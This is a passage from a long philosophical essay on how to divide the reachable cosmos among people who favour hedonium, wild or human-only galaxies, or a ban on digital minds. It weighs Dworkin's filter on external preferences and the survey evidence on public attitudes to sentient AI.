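The speed of travel would set the pace of settlement instead. If settlers spread at a steady speed through evenly scattered galaxies, the volume they have reached grows with the cube of the time, so they pass one-eighth of the final volume at half of the final time. If settlement took ten billion years, they would have five billion years of warning rather than 60 years. The expansion of space would change these figures, but it wouldn't cause the sudden exhaustion that the rule guards against.

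Seven-eighths of the galaxies is a great deal to give up for a safeguard that is no longer needed. Future people might still want to save some resources for later, but that is a reason to use galaxies slowly, not to keep them wild. Elvis and Milligan think it would take almost fictionally extreme considerations to justify sacrificing the only known remnant of life from beyond Earth. That point does carry over, because planets with life of their own have a strong claim to protection in any galaxy.

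Fear of suffering is a better reason than love of wilderness to leave distant galaxies unsettled. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, from some suffering-focused perspectives, the only good outcome might be to keep most of the reachable cosmos as an eternal nature preserve. If settlers would bring terrible suffering with them, it would be just as bad in the billionth galaxy as in the first. But this argument applies only to settlement that risks causing suffering, so it gives no reason to object to hedonium that reliably contained none.

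### Does humanity have a special claim?

Some preservationists prefer a human cosmos to a wild one. Bernard Williams's essay *The Human Prejudice* is the best-known philosophical defence of caring about human beings because they are human. Critics call this speciesism and compare it with racism. Williams thought these critics assumed that anyone who favours humans must believe humans matter more to the universe. He denied that the universe has a point of view, and found it unsurprising that humans matter more "to us".

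When people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they try to save them without asking how intelligent or self-aware they are. Williams thought that "it's a human being" is by itself a reason to do so. He contrasted this with racism. Once racists had to justify themselves, "he's black" was not enough, and they had to invent false claims about intelligence or character. People who favour humans don't usually rely on such claims.

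The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objected that this difference is an accident of history, as Grau (2016) explains in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. A racist could treat race as a basic reason and offer no excuse, and that would not make racism any better. Grau, who defends Williams, answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes work and never claimed that the difference proved the human preference innocent. This is a fair reading, but it leaves Savulescu's moral question open, because a preference can be deep and widely shared and still be unfair.

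In Williams's strongest case, wiser and better aliens arrive and conclude that the universe would improve if they removed us. Few people would feel obliged to help them. Williams thought people could resist out of loyalty to their species, much as a cultural group may resist another that wants to dominate or absorb it.

But that loyalty justifies protecting existing people from removal, and it doesn't obviously entitle them to every uninhabited galaxy. A mother may feed her own children before anyone else's, but she may not stop strangers on another continent from having children. The share compromise gives humans a secure place of their own, so it meets most of what people can reasonably demand on the basis of that loyalty.

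Williams also remarked that other animals can't ask for a justification, and that oppressed human groups came of age when they began to speak for themselves. Digital minds might be able to ask for a justification. It would be harder to answer "Because you are not one of us" to a digital mind that had learned a human language and loved human music. That answer might not even be true, since we could define "us" by a shared history and culture as easily as by biology.

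Continuity is a better reason for wanting a human future. People may want their languages, faiths and unfinished projects to go on, and want their descendants to feel at home somewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that if fast-growing populations of digital minds received full voting rights, they could soon control how society is run, and that on views that give human values special importance, almost everything worthwhile might be lost. That is a good reason to protect human institutions within the human share, but not to keep other minds out of galaxies that no human institution governs, because human traditions can continue alongside others.

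A small human region need not be bleak. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future with a tiny fraction of the greatest possible value could sound barren or hollow without being so. One example might be our own world with all the harm and pain removed.

Williams's argument also applies to the impartialist. If the universe has no point of view, it doesn't favor hedonium any more than it favors humans. Williams attacked the idea of an impartial observer who takes on everyone's suffering, and said that someone guided by such an observer would want to annihilate the planet. Grau reports an objection from Savulescu and Peter Singer that Williams considered only suffering. An observer who also felt all the pleasure in a galaxy of hedonium might be delighted. But the impartialist still has to persuade people that they should care what such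 an observer would feel.

### Would a fuller cosmos be worse?

Another argument for a mostly empty or human cosmos is that a smaller population would live better. Critics call people who make it "cosmic NIMBYs", after residents who say "not in my back yard" when someone wants to build homes nearby. The comparison is unflattering because those residents have homes and political influence, which the people who would move in often lack. In the cosmic case, the newcomers would be people who might exist in the future, and they have no influence at all.

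The argument fails as a complaint about crowding, because the share compromise does not change the human share, whatever happens elsewhere. A larger civilisation might also produce more art and science, and more kinds of community to choose from. There could be a shortage if very many people each wanted a private planet, but digital minds could have tastes that take few resources to satisfy, such as writing poetry with friends.

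On the moral version, a high average level of welfare matters more than a large total. Suppose ten billion people have welfare of 100, and someone creates 90 billion more at 60. Nobody is worse off, and the newcomers are glad to be alive, but the average falls from 100 to 64. If only the average matters, creating them was a mistake. A strong reason to reject this principle is that it also implies that if everyone suffers at −100, creating more people who suffer at −90 would be an improvement.

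Some other theories reflect the concern about average welfare without having this result. Under critical-level theories, adding a life is an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some positive level. This gives a good reason not to fill the galaxies with lives barely worth living, but not necessarily a reason against filling them with excellent ones.

Neither kind of theory reliably supports the hedonium objector. If each piece of hedonium is a long-lasting subject with far more welfare than any human, adding more raises average welfare. If hedonium consists of very brief subjects, each may have too little lifetime welfare to reach the critical level, and Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a future of happy but very short-lived beings could then have negative value. The verdict depends on how one counts the subjects in a block of hedonium, a question that people who worry about crowding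 have had no reason to consider.

### What good and bad objections change

On this view, a good objection changes what everyone has reason to do with the rest of the cosmos. If love and knowledge are important goods, the impartialist was wrong about what produces the most value, and he should want the galaxy of musicians for his own reasons. He gives nothing up by changing his plans, and the objector has no claim to extra galaxies for having been right. If her arguments fail, she keeps the same share as everyone else and has no claim to more, however upset she is.

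Preservationists would get part of what they want, because the reasons for protecting inhabited planets and remarkable places are good enough to change how settlers should behave, but the reasons for leaving nearly everything wild are weak. People who want only humans to settle the cosmos would get less, because loyalty and continuity are reasons for a secure human region and little beyond it. Objections to digital minds existing anywhere depend on further arguments about what creating them would do.

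The case against hedonium is harder to settle, because nobody knows which theory of well-being is true. Suppose that a galaxy of hedonium is worth 100 if hedonism is true and nothing if an objective list theory is true, while a galaxy of musicians is worth 40 if hedonism is true and 100 if an objective list theory is true. An impartialist who maximizes expected value should choose hedonium only if he is more than 62.5% confident in hedonism. Even if the musicians were worth only 1 on hedonism, he would need to be slightly more than 50% confident. An impartialist with serious doubts about hedonism therefore has a reason to avoid hedonium regardless of how many people dislike it.

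These figures assume that the best possible galaxy is worth the same on both theories, and nobody knows how to check that. Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much such assumptions matter by comparing a safe plan for the future with a more ambitious but riskier one. Some ways of putting different moral theories on a common scale favour the safe plan, while another strongly favours the ambitious one.

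A more basic liberal worry is that deciding by merit requires a judge. Impartialists and preservationists will each find the other's reasons weak. Liberals in the tradition of John Rawls expect thoughtful people to keep disagreeing about what is valuable for as long as they are free to think. Catholics and Protestants made peace without agreeing about God, and neither would have accepted terms that let the other decide whose faith had merit. People who disagree about hedonium likewise need terms they can each accept without first giving up their own view. They can't all accept a rule that bad objections count for nothing if they disagree about which objections are bad.

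The liberal reply doesn't imply that all uses of a galaxy are equally good. Moorhouse and MacAskill criticise "easygoing liberalism", which comes closer to saying so. On that view, a future is mostly great as long as people are rich and free to live as they like. They argue that a world of a hundred billion free and happy people could still lose most of the possible value, for example by staying small or mistreating digital minds. A fair division on terms that everyone accepts will also waste most of the cosmos if hedonism is true and most owners prefer musicians.

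A liberal can accept that risk and still want the arguments to matter. Under fair terms, they matter by persuading owners to change what they do with their own galaxies. But an owner who is persuaded after building hedonium throughout his share may be unable to undo it. So even someone who finds the preservationist's reasons weak might agree to leave many galaxies untouched while people continue to argue. Waiting would leave fewer resources to use, because stars burn their fuel and the expansion of space gradually carries distant galaxies out of reach.

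## Whether excluding external preferences also excludes the impartialist's

The impartialist's wish is about what other beings will enjoy in galaxies where he will never live, so it is external by Dworkin's definition. He might welcome Dworkin's filter, because the share compromise leaves nearly all of the cosmos to impartialist ends, and once officials discard the wishes of the hedonium objector, the preservationist and the prohibitionist, nobody seems to be left who objects to using the rest for as much happiness as possible. But the filter would discard his own wish too. This symmetry argument extends Dworkin's view, since he did not apply his rule to beings who may never exist.

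Suppose that, of 100 people, 10 want a certain galaxy to be full of hedonium, 60 want it to contain none and 30 don't care, and that all these wishes are equally strong. If officials count every wish, the objectors win by 60 to 10. If they discard only the objections, the advocates win by 10 to 0. If they discard everyone's external preferences, they have no wishes left to count.

An even-handed filter doesn't support the share compromise either. The filter sets w to 0 for everyone in the formula (1 − w)P + wE, where w is the weight a person puts on the rest of the cosmos. A total utilitarian who puts almost all his weight on the rest is about 99.99% satisfied with policy C. After filtering, officials would record him as 99% satisfied, like anyone else with a generous share, and as slightly better off under policy A, which gives humans everything. If officials count only what living people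 want for themselves, A narrowly beats C, B comes last, and they have no reason to give 99.99% of the cosmos to anyone else.

### Four claims on one galaxy

The filter removes the hedonium advocate's wish, but it also removes many generous wishes whose aims are still supported by the beneficiaries' own preferences. Dworkin did not object to citizens voting for foreign aid, or for conservation on behalf of later generations, out of a disinterested sense of fairness. If officials ignore a donor's wish that strangers have enough to eat, they can still count the strangers' own wish to eat. Later generations will want clean rivers, and they will exist whether or not today's voters care about them.

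Hedonium has no such beneficiary. It doesn't exist yet and never will unless somebody makes it, so its advocate can't point to anyone who is waiting for a galaxy. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay on preference utilitarianism describes a universe of stars and lifeless planets, and its author finds it intuitive that nothing matters there, because nobody is around to care. An impartialist can answer that such a universe is a terrible waste, but he is then making a claim about value rather than passing on somebody's complaint.

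The objector is in the same position. Hedonium in an empty galaxy would harm no neighbours, and the digital musicians she would rather see there don't exist either. Her claim can count only if hedonium would threaten her own share, or if she can argue that hedonium would have little value.

A person who wants torture forbidden in every galaxy also has an external preference, at least if she expects no torture herself. The filter removes this preference, however many people share it. This doesn't weaken the case for a ban, because a victim's wish for the pain to stop is about his own life and counts in full. The torturer's enjoyment doesn't count against that wish, because the enjoyment depends on what happens to someone else.

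Chang recounts Amartya Sen's comparison of two societies. In one, the government takes wealth from a richer man and gives it to a poorer one. In the other, it lets the poorer man torture the richer one, and each man ends up exactly as well off as he would have been after the transfer. A welfarist has to rank the two outcomes equally, but officials who filter out the torturer's enjoyment don't have to.

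A ban on torture can also protect beings who don't exist yet, since it applies only where somebody exists to suffer. Population ethicists call the resulting difference the procreation asymmetry, in which a possible life's misery is a reason not to create it but its happiness is no reason to create it. Total utilitarians reject the asymmetry. If they are right, possible hedonium has a claim, but so do the possible musicians who would need the same galaxy, and officials would still have to choose between them.

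A skilled torturer could evade a ban that rested only on what victims say they want. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay describes a pig whose overriding desire is to be brutally tortured, although it is in agony throughout. It also describes an artificial mind in which the signal from the emotional centre flips on its way to the part that controls motivation. Such minds would ask for their own torture, and the filter would count the request as a personal preference. The essay compares the second case to a rigged election and suggests giving most weight to what the feeling parts of the mind voted for. On that approach, the ban still applies because suffering counts against torture even when the victim requests it.

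The remaining claimant is a digital composer who would live in the galaxy if someone created her. She doesn't exist yet, so she has no preferences for the filter to remove. Once she exists, her wishes for her own life will be personal preferences, and Shulman and Bostrom expect that some digital minds could have superhumanly strong claims to resources. The filter would protect her from neighbours who despised her, but it would not give her a claim to be created.

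This creates a loophole. Officials would ignore an impartialist's external preference for filling a galaxy with happy minds. But an impartialist who got there first and created 80 billion of them would have turned that one preference into 80 billion sets of personal ones, ten times as many as living humans have. A preservationist can't do the same, because rocks have no preferences. Without an earlier rule about who may create minds, and where, the filter would favor whoever moved fastest, and the filter can't supply that rule. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* says that creating such minds is probably right if adding happy people to the world is good. If it isn't, the answer depends on whether those who already exist would benefit.

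### Is impartial value a preference at all?

An impartialist may say that he never asked anyone to satisfy his wishes. He thinks a galaxy of happy beings would be good, and would be just as good if he had never lived. Dworkin's rule lets people argue for what they believe, so it allows this reply.

Dworkin also left some room for judgements of value. He imagined a discovery that arousing literature of every kind, including Shakespeare and the Bible, contributed to crime. A government could then ban most pornography but spare Shakespeare because it judged his work worth the crime it caused. That judgement would be about books, not their readers' character, so it would not violate anyone's right to moral independence. By analogy, officials could decide that hedonium is a better use of a galaxy than bare rock without thinking less of people who prefer the rock.

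But the objector can argue the same way, because she too has a view about what is good. Officials could decide that musicians are worth more than hedonium without thinking less of the advocate. Both theories are then readmitted, and the filter favours neither. Dworkin also warned that officials might use literary judgements to hide contempt for certain readers, and that a cautious society might forbid such judgements.

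Some liberals would allow neither theory. Under Bruce Ackerman's principle of neutrality, as Chang reports it, nobody may justify a legal regime by claiming that "his conception of the good is better" than a fellow citizen's. Even a committed utilitarian may doubt that argument can settle the matter. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi held that reason can prove only conditional conclusions, such as what a person should do if he wants an impartially sympathetic observer to approve. He thought people could discuss morality rationally only if they shared some basic commitments.

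Harsanyi also rejected hedonism as a basis for utilitarianism, partly because he saw no reason for a moral theory to prejudge whether people always seek pleasure. It would be odd for a society to count preferences for that reason, discard all the external ones, and then use hedonism to decide how to use 99.99% of the cosmos. Harsanyi didn't consider this combination, but his reasoning counts against it.

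In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill don't expect everyone to agree on a theory of value either. They think the most likely route to a mostly great future is partial moral agreement combined with trade or compromise. Impartialists in a divided society can try to persuade others, but they can't treat their theory as settled when the society decides who gets the galaxies.

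### Whose share is the rest?

A simpler defence is that the advocate is only using what belongs to him. If he owns a galaxy, the objector is trying to control someone else's property. A note in *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* mentions a related argument by the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who would exclude moralistic preferences because laws based on them strip their victims of autonomy. A ban on hedonium would take a choice away from an owner while leaving the objector every choice about her own share.

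This is a good defence of what the advocate does with his own share. But under policy C, living people's shares add up to 0.01% of the cosmos, and his is no bigger than hers. He needs some other claim to the remaining 99.99%. He can't say that nobody else wants it for themselves, because he doesn't want it for himself either. He can't say that using it takes nothing from others, because nobody else can decide what to do with a galaxy once he has turned it into hedonium. If he says he would put it to the best use, he is relying on his theory of value again.

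Getting there first wouldn't give him clear ownership under current law. The Prindle Institute (2024), an ethics centre, explains that the Outer Space Treaty bars nations from appropriating outer space and requires them to explore and use it for the benefit of all countries. The Moon Treaty calls the Moon and its resources "the common heritage of mankind". Few countries have ratified the Moon Treaty, the rules on private ownership have gaps, and nobody drafted either treaty with other galaxies in mind. Still, their wording fits a claim shared by everyone better than a claim held by whoever arrives first.

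We can test the advocate's defence by asking whether he would respect a preservationist's right to own a galaxy and leave it empty. If he would, he has to explain why impartialists should own so much more than preservationists do. If he wouldn't, ownership isn't his real reason.

A total utilitarian will find it hard to give the first answer. Harsanyi let people do somewhat less than the most good, because they value choosing for themselves. In his model, a person may choose an act with social utility W₂ over the best act, with utility W₁, as long as W₂ + V is at least W₁, where V is the value of free choice. His example was reading a book for entertainment instead of looking after the poor. For an empty galaxy, we would have to weigh V against at least 10⁴⁹ digital lives, on the figures from Bostrom and his co-authors. If those lives would be happy and their happiness counts, no plausible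 V is large enough.

### Would it help to filter only hostile preferences?

Harsanyi's original filter looks more promising for impartialists. It removed only antisocial preferences such as envy and malice, so a wish to create happy beings would pass. The objection to hedonium would also pass unless it were hostile to someone.

Harsanyi was concerned with people who want to hurt a third person, and it is hard to say whom the objector to hedonium would hurt. An empty galaxy has no one in it, and hedonium that nobody makes doesn't suffer from its absence. The advocate will be disappointed, but the objector needn't bear him any malice, any more than a woman who votes against her neighbour's plan for a park. Harsanyi did not discuss beings who might never exist, but on the most natural extension of his reasoning, the objector's wish counts. The advocates then lose again by 60 to 10 in the example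 of 100 people.

Some objections would fail his test. If a man objects because he can't bear anyone being happier than he is, his motive is envy, and officials could ignore him. Someone who wanted to destroy hedonium that already existed might be trying to hurt it, if hedonium has interests. But a woman who thinks that a galaxy of bliss would be a waste is neither envious nor trying to hurt anyone.

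An impartialist could look for a filter that removes the objector's wish and keeps the advocate's. Chang reports Bernard Williams's suggestion that utilitarians should ignore pains people feel only because of views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. This might remove the objector's distress and keep the advocate's disappointment, but only by assuming the theory they disagree about. The economist Peter Hammond proposed counting self-interested preferences and those that are "good" by ethical criteria. Somebody would then have to decide whether the objector's wish was good. Harsanyi knew that he had no general test. He noted that the philosopher Leonard Nelson had distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests without giving a clear criterion, and he thought a satisfactory theory of the difference would be a major step forward.

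Keeping only the kind wishes would also bring back Dworkin's problem with Sarah. The philosopher Jean Hampton, whom Chang cites, had a similar worry about an ideal social contract and thought its parties should set aside benevolent concern for others as well as malice. If she is right, the impartialist's wish must also be excluded.

### Deciding the rest without external preferences

If officials exclude every external preference, including the impartialist's, they could divide the rest of the cosmos equally, use it according to a theory of value, or leave it unused.

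*On Environmental Justice, Part II* illustrates equal division with a world of two people, Adam and Ben, and 200 units of manna, a perfectly divisible resource that they can turn into other goods. Supporters of equal division agree that each should get 100 units, with none left over. If eight billion people divided 10¹⁸ stars in the same way, each would get 125 million.

Stars are less uniform than manna, and supporters of equal division disagree about how to compare unlike shares. *Natural Resources* adds that defenders of equal shares usually mean equal shares of the benefits of resources, not of the resources themselves, which would be hard to measure. Dividing resources by weight, for instance, would make little sense.

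Neither work applies its principle to the cosmos, but the distinction matters a great deal there. If benefiting people means satisfying what they want for themselves, a tiny part of the cosmos is enough to give everyone nearly equal benefits, and the principle doesn't settle what happens to the rest. If people instead own equal parts of everything, their wishes about galaxies count again, as decisions about their own property. If 1% of people were impartialists, they would control 1% of the cosmos unless other owners gave or sold them more, whereas the share compromise would devote 99.99% of it to their ends.

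Equal ownership also requires a decision about who counts as an owner. If every digital mind receives an equal share when it comes into existence, anyone who can copy minds can gain more property for their side by doing so. If digital minds receive nothing, they will live on other people's property from the start.

Using a theory of value would avoid dividing the galaxies among owners, and supporters of the share compromise rely on one when they reserve the rest for creating as much value as possible. But a divided society would need some way to choose the theory. If it held a vote, people who object to hedonium would vote against theories that favour it, so the preferences that the filter removed would still influence the result.

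Leaving the rest unused would favor some external preferences over others, though it may seem neutral because it wouldn't reduce anyone's personal share if people could keep the same wealth without using the rest. The prohibitionist and the strictest preservationist want it left unused, so officials who chose this as a default would grant wishes they had discarded. A total utilitarian would regard the result as an almost complete loss.

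Equal ownership is the most promising of these options for a society that disagrees about hedonium, because it requires the least agreement about what is good. But it also removes the separate pool of resources that made the share compromise so attractive to impartialists. They would instead have to win over the other owners, most of whom would have far more stars than they could use for themselves.

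## How common and how strong such preferences are

To win over the other owners of the cosmos, impartialists would need to know how many of those owners object to hedonium or digital minds, and how much the objectors would give up to prevent them. Shulman and Bostrom's 90% estimate fails for anyone who puts more than about 9% of her weight on the rest of the cosmos and gets nothing she wants there. No survey seems to have measured that weight or asked the public about hedonium or distant galaxies. The closest evidence comes from surveys about sentient AI, space settlement and the size of civilisations, and nearly all of it is American.

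### Who wants to ban sentient AI?

The prohibitionist's preference seems to be the most common. In November and December 2024 the Sentience Institute, a US research organisation that studies attitudes to animals and AI, surveyed 1,099 American adults whose age, education, income and other traits matched the census. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI. In earlier waves of the survey, support was 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023.

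These percentages leave out people with no opinion and include everyone who agreed even "somewhat". Someone who would sacrifice a lot for a ban therefore counts the same as someone who mildly likes the idea.

In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) give the wording of a statement from a supplement to the 2023 survey: "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs." They defined sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. Most people would take "global" to mean the whole Earth, and the statement doesn't mention other galaxies or the distant future. Someone might want a ban today because nobody knows how to keep such minds safe or content, but not object to them in a galaxy that settlers reach a billion years from now.

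The result also depends on whom researchers ask and what else they ask about. When the institute gave the 2024 survey to 1,510 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, only 57% supported the ban. These people were more liberal and less religious than the main sample, and more of them had talked with a robot or AI (64% compared with 29%), but such differences explained little of the gap in attitudes. In 2023, support was 62% in the main survey, which focused more on morality, and about 70% in the supplement, where many of the other questions concerned danger and safety. Each of these gaps is about as large as the rise in support since 2021.

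Fear for human beings seems to explain much of this support. In the supplement, Pauketat and colleagues combined support for this ban and for bans on AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids into one measure. People who scored high on it tended to see AI as more threatening and to care less about how people treat AIs. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat 2026) reports that trust and perceived risk predict support for strong regulation, including bans on sentient AI. If people mainly fear for themselves and their families, a secure share for humans would meet much of their objection.

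Some people, unlike prohibitionists, would stop objecting to superhuman AI if it were proven safe. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 US adults that autumn and found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe.

Opposition to mind uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) is harder to explain by fear. People read in the supplement that uploaded humans might use fewer resources, escape disease and do more to improve the world, but also that they might no longer be truly human. About 59% opposed uploading. Many of them were probably thinking about whether they would want to be uploaded themselves, but the statement they rejected was about what humans in general should do.

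Few of the people who want a ban seem to regard digital minds with contempt. According to *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024), the most common view is that future AIs could be conscious and would then deserve some moral consideration, though less than humans. The share of true prohibitionists, who would object even to safe and happy digital minds in a remote galaxy, is therefore probably much smaller than 66%.

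### How full should the cosmos be?

Preservationists seem to be rarer, though the evidence is thin. An older online survey asked 403 college-educated Americans whether they hoped humanity would spread to other solar systems. The average answer was 4.71 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Only 24 people were strongly opposed, and about half of them thought settlement was unlikely or impossible. Most of the others, less than 3% of the sample, gave reasons closer to the preservationist's, usually that humanity would be a disaster for other solar systems.

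People with impartialist reasons were rarer still. Of the 75 people strongly in favour of settlement, most mentioned discovery or survival. Only one wanted it so that more people could exist, even though everyone had just read a passage arguing for a large population and for spreading beyond the Solar System. Even in the effective altruism movement, where impartialists are probably more common, one survey asked whether most of the future's expected value lies in digital or other non-biological minds, and 22% agreed while 47% disagreed.

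Other surveys include questions about the cosmos but not about the conflict. In a questionnaire that accompanies Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, the Future of Life Institute asks, "Do you want life spreading into the cosmos?" A preservationist who wants wild galaxies would answer differently from one who wants human galaxies, and someone who objects to hedonium could say yes and still reject what the impartialist plans to spread.

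Experiments on population size are more relevant to the dispute. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine of them, with 5,776 participants. In one, 789 Americans compared pairs of civilisations that would last for millions of years and differ only in size. Some participants compared civilisations where everyone was happy, others compared civilisations where everyone was unhappy, and both groups also compared civilisations whose members had neutral lives. They rated each pair on a scale from 1 (strong preference for the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strong preference for the larger one), with 4 meaning no preference.

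| Sizes compared | Happy lives | Neutral lives | Unhappy lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 people | 5.12 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.32 |

The average participant slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion, whereas a total utilitarian would strongly prefer ten billion. The median answer for the ideal size of a happy civilisation was 1.5 million. The instructions ruled out overcrowding and shortages, but some participants worried about crowding anyway. The instructions also left open whether there were other civilisations, so people who want each civilisation to be small might not mind if there were billions of small civilisations.

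In another experiment, these participants thought it good to add one very happy person to an empty world, but less good to add one to a world that already held ten billion neutral people. So it seems their wish for new happy lives can be satisfied, unlike the impartialist's. Most people may not share his enthusiasm for filling the galaxies, but an average of 3.71 on this scale suggests only a mild preference against it.

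They felt more strongly about misery, and increasingly so as the numbers grew. This suggests that a reliable guarantee against suffering might reassure more people than a large reserve of empty galaxies. Such a guarantee would not satisfy anyone who objects to happy digital minds or to hedonium.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Scope insensitivity means valuing a large amount of something hardly more than a small amount. The standard example comes from a 1992 study by William Desvousges and colleagues, who asked different groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. According to Caviola and colleagues, the groups offered roughly the same amount.

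Adding up existence values can overstate the total. If a woman in Kansas would pay $10 to protect one Alaskan bay and also $10 to protect ten, economists who ask her about each bay separately and add her answers will record $100 for the same ten bays. Her answers may show that she wants to contribute to a good cause rather than how much she values any particular bay.

The economist Richard Carson and others reply that better-designed surveys usually do find sensitivity to scope. If they are right, the bird study's result was due more to its questionnaire than to human nature. But people can be sensitive to scope without valuing things in proportion to their number. Someone who would pay $10 for one bay and $20 for a hundred is sensitive to scope, but would take much less to satisfy than someone who would pay $1,000 for the hundred.

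Scope insensitivity makes the share compromise easier for some people to accept and harder for others. Suppose one wild galaxy gives a preservationist 95% of the satisfaction he could get from any number of them. Impartialists could then nearly satisfy him by leaving one galaxy wild, and they would give up very little.

Suppose that a single galaxy of hedonium frustrates the hedonium objector 95% as much as any number of galaxies could. Reducing hedonium from a million galaxies to one would then remove at most 5% of her frustration, and only a complete ban would remove the rest. If her frustration were proportional to the amount of hedonium, the same reduction would remove 99.9999% of it.

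Some objections may depend little on the number of instances. In one experiment, Caviola and colleagues asked about adding a single person in extreme misery to a world of ten billion people with neutral lives. On average, participants judged that this made the world worse, rating the change 3.14 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no change, or 0.86 below the midpoint. In the comparison of unhappy civilisations, which involved nine billion extra unhappy people, the average was only 1.68 below the midpoint. This is weak evidence about how much people's concern grows with the number of people affected, because the questions differ and the scale stops at 1.

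An offer's wording may matter as much as its size. Caviola and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment in which people preferred saving 225 out of 300 lives to saving 230 out of 900, apparently because they paid more attention to the proportion than to the number. If there are a billion reachable galaxies, a preservationist might be delighted by an offer to keep a million of them wild, but insulted if the same offer were described as leaving 99.9% unprotected.

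### Would people stand by their answers?

Most people have never thought about these questions. In one survey, experts gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that somebody will create them. Lucius Caviola, discussing the survey in an interview for PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, thought most people would find these estimates much more surprising than he did. In the Sentience Institute's main 2024 sample, 40% were unsure whether AI could ever be sentient, and 17% believed that sentient AI already existed. These two groups may have had very different things in mind when they answered the question about a ban.

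People also misunderstand unfamiliar numbers. In one population experiment, the researchers told 622 people that zero on a happiness scale meant a neutral state, but 159 of them gave a different answer when later asked what it meant. In another, only 47% recognised that 4,000 people at happiness level 60 have the same total happiness as 6,000 people at level 40.

Small changes to a question can also produce very different answers. When participants judged a whole population in which happiness and suffering were mild and equally intense, they wanted about 62% of people to be happy before they would call it good overall. In a pilot study, participants said how many happy people would justify pushing a button that also created ten people who generally suffer. Their median answer was 1,000, or 99% of the new population. Over 98% of participants in one experiment were willing to answer such questions,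 so they didn't find them meaningless. But officials who tried to add up these preferences would get different totals depending on the wording.

People often express less concern when acting on it would cost them money. The 403 Americans in the settlement survey gave an average rating of 6.03 out of 7 to the claim that we should do more to help future generations. Their average fell to 4.25 when they considered paying five percentage points more in tax for this. Some of the 66% who supported a ban on sentient AI in a survey might likewise support it less if it made medicine more expensive or slowed the growth of their own wealth.

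Their objections may still be sincere. Someone who can barely pay her rent may offer nothing to protect a distant galaxy, but under policy C she would own thousands of stars and might gladly give up half of them to protect it. If Forethought is right that wealth loses value faster for self-interested goals than for ideological ones, what people will pay today may understate how much they would sacrifice once they are very rich.

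Reflection may bring some people closer to the impartialist's view without making them agree with it. Caviola and colleagues asked participants whether 1,000 people at a happiness level of 100 or 100,000 people at 70 would be better, telling some to follow their first reaction and others to think long and hard. On a scale where higher numbers favoured the larger population, the first group averaged 3.51 and the second 4.21. But when the larger population was a billion people at a level of 50, the second group averaged only 3.55. They leaned towards the thousand very happy people, although the billion had 500,000 times as much total happiness.

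A few minutes of careful thought is also very different from years of argument. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* describes an experiment by Allen and Caviola (2024) in which people had a brief conversation with a chatbot instructed to persuade them that harming digital humans would be as bad as harming a typical human. Their moral concern for digital humans rose significantly. This shows that opinions about digital minds are easy to change, at least for a while, although the chatbot argued for only one side. If a short conversation can change people's preferences, chatbot designers could influence any decision that depends on counting those preferences.

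### A survey about the galaxies themselves

A better survey would first explain the choice in plain language and test whether people understood it. It would then describe three outcomes. In the best, a respondent has a generous share and the rest of the cosmos is used as she wishes. In the worst, she has no share and the rest is used in a way she rejects. In the middle one, she has the same generous share, but other people fill every other galaxy with hedonium.

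Researchers could then offer her the middle outcome for certain or a gamble between the best and the worst, and find the chance p of the best outcome at which she can't choose between them. If the share alone satisfies 99% of her wishes for herself, the weight w that she puts on the rest is:

w = 1 − p/0.99

Her weight is about 9% if she is undecided at p = 0.9 and about 29% if she is undecided at p = 0.7. Many people find gambles confusing, so researchers should also ask how much of her own share she would give up to stop the hedonium, and check whether the two answers agree.

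To test for scope insensitivity, the survey could tell different groups that hedonium would fill one galaxy, a thousand or all of them. If people object to filling one galaxy almost as much as to filling all of them, dividing up the cosmos won't satisfy them. The survey could ask other groups about galaxies of happy digital musicians, human settlements or untouched stars. This would distinguish people who dislike hedonium from those who dislike all digital minds and those who want space left alone. The survey should also tell some respondents that they will never learn what happened, to show whether they care about the galaxies or only about hearing bad news.

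The researchers should also ask about reasons, since someone who fears digital minds will suffer may change her answer if told they will not. They could ask everything again a month later, after giving people good arguments from several sides. The sample should cover many countries, because the compromise offers a share to everyone alive and only about one person in 25 is American.

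## Vetoes on creating digital minds

The prohibitionist is the hardest person for the share compromise to satisfy, because she would accept nothing less than a veto. She wants the power to forbid a use of resources outright, rather than just having others weigh her preference against their own. If she were given that power, the impartialist would lose almost everything.

But people who oppose digital minds may want quite different things. Some want none anywhere, and only this demand would rule out the compromise. Some object only to digital minds near humans, and the impartialist would lose very little by agreeing. Some want none with bad lives, and he probably agrees with them. Others accept that such minds will exist but don't want the law to treat them as persons.

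People who want to prevent digital minds from having bad lives can easily come to oppose creating any digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman's deliberately tentative list, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), argues that preventing bad lives would require society to regulate who makes digital minds and to monitor privately owned computers, because an owner could imprison or torture a mind without anyone noticing. The inspector might itself be a digital mind that forgets everything it saw except whether a crime was taking place. Someone who doubts that inspectors could cover every galaxy may conclude that the only safe option is to create no digital minds.

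### Agar and the duty to give everything away

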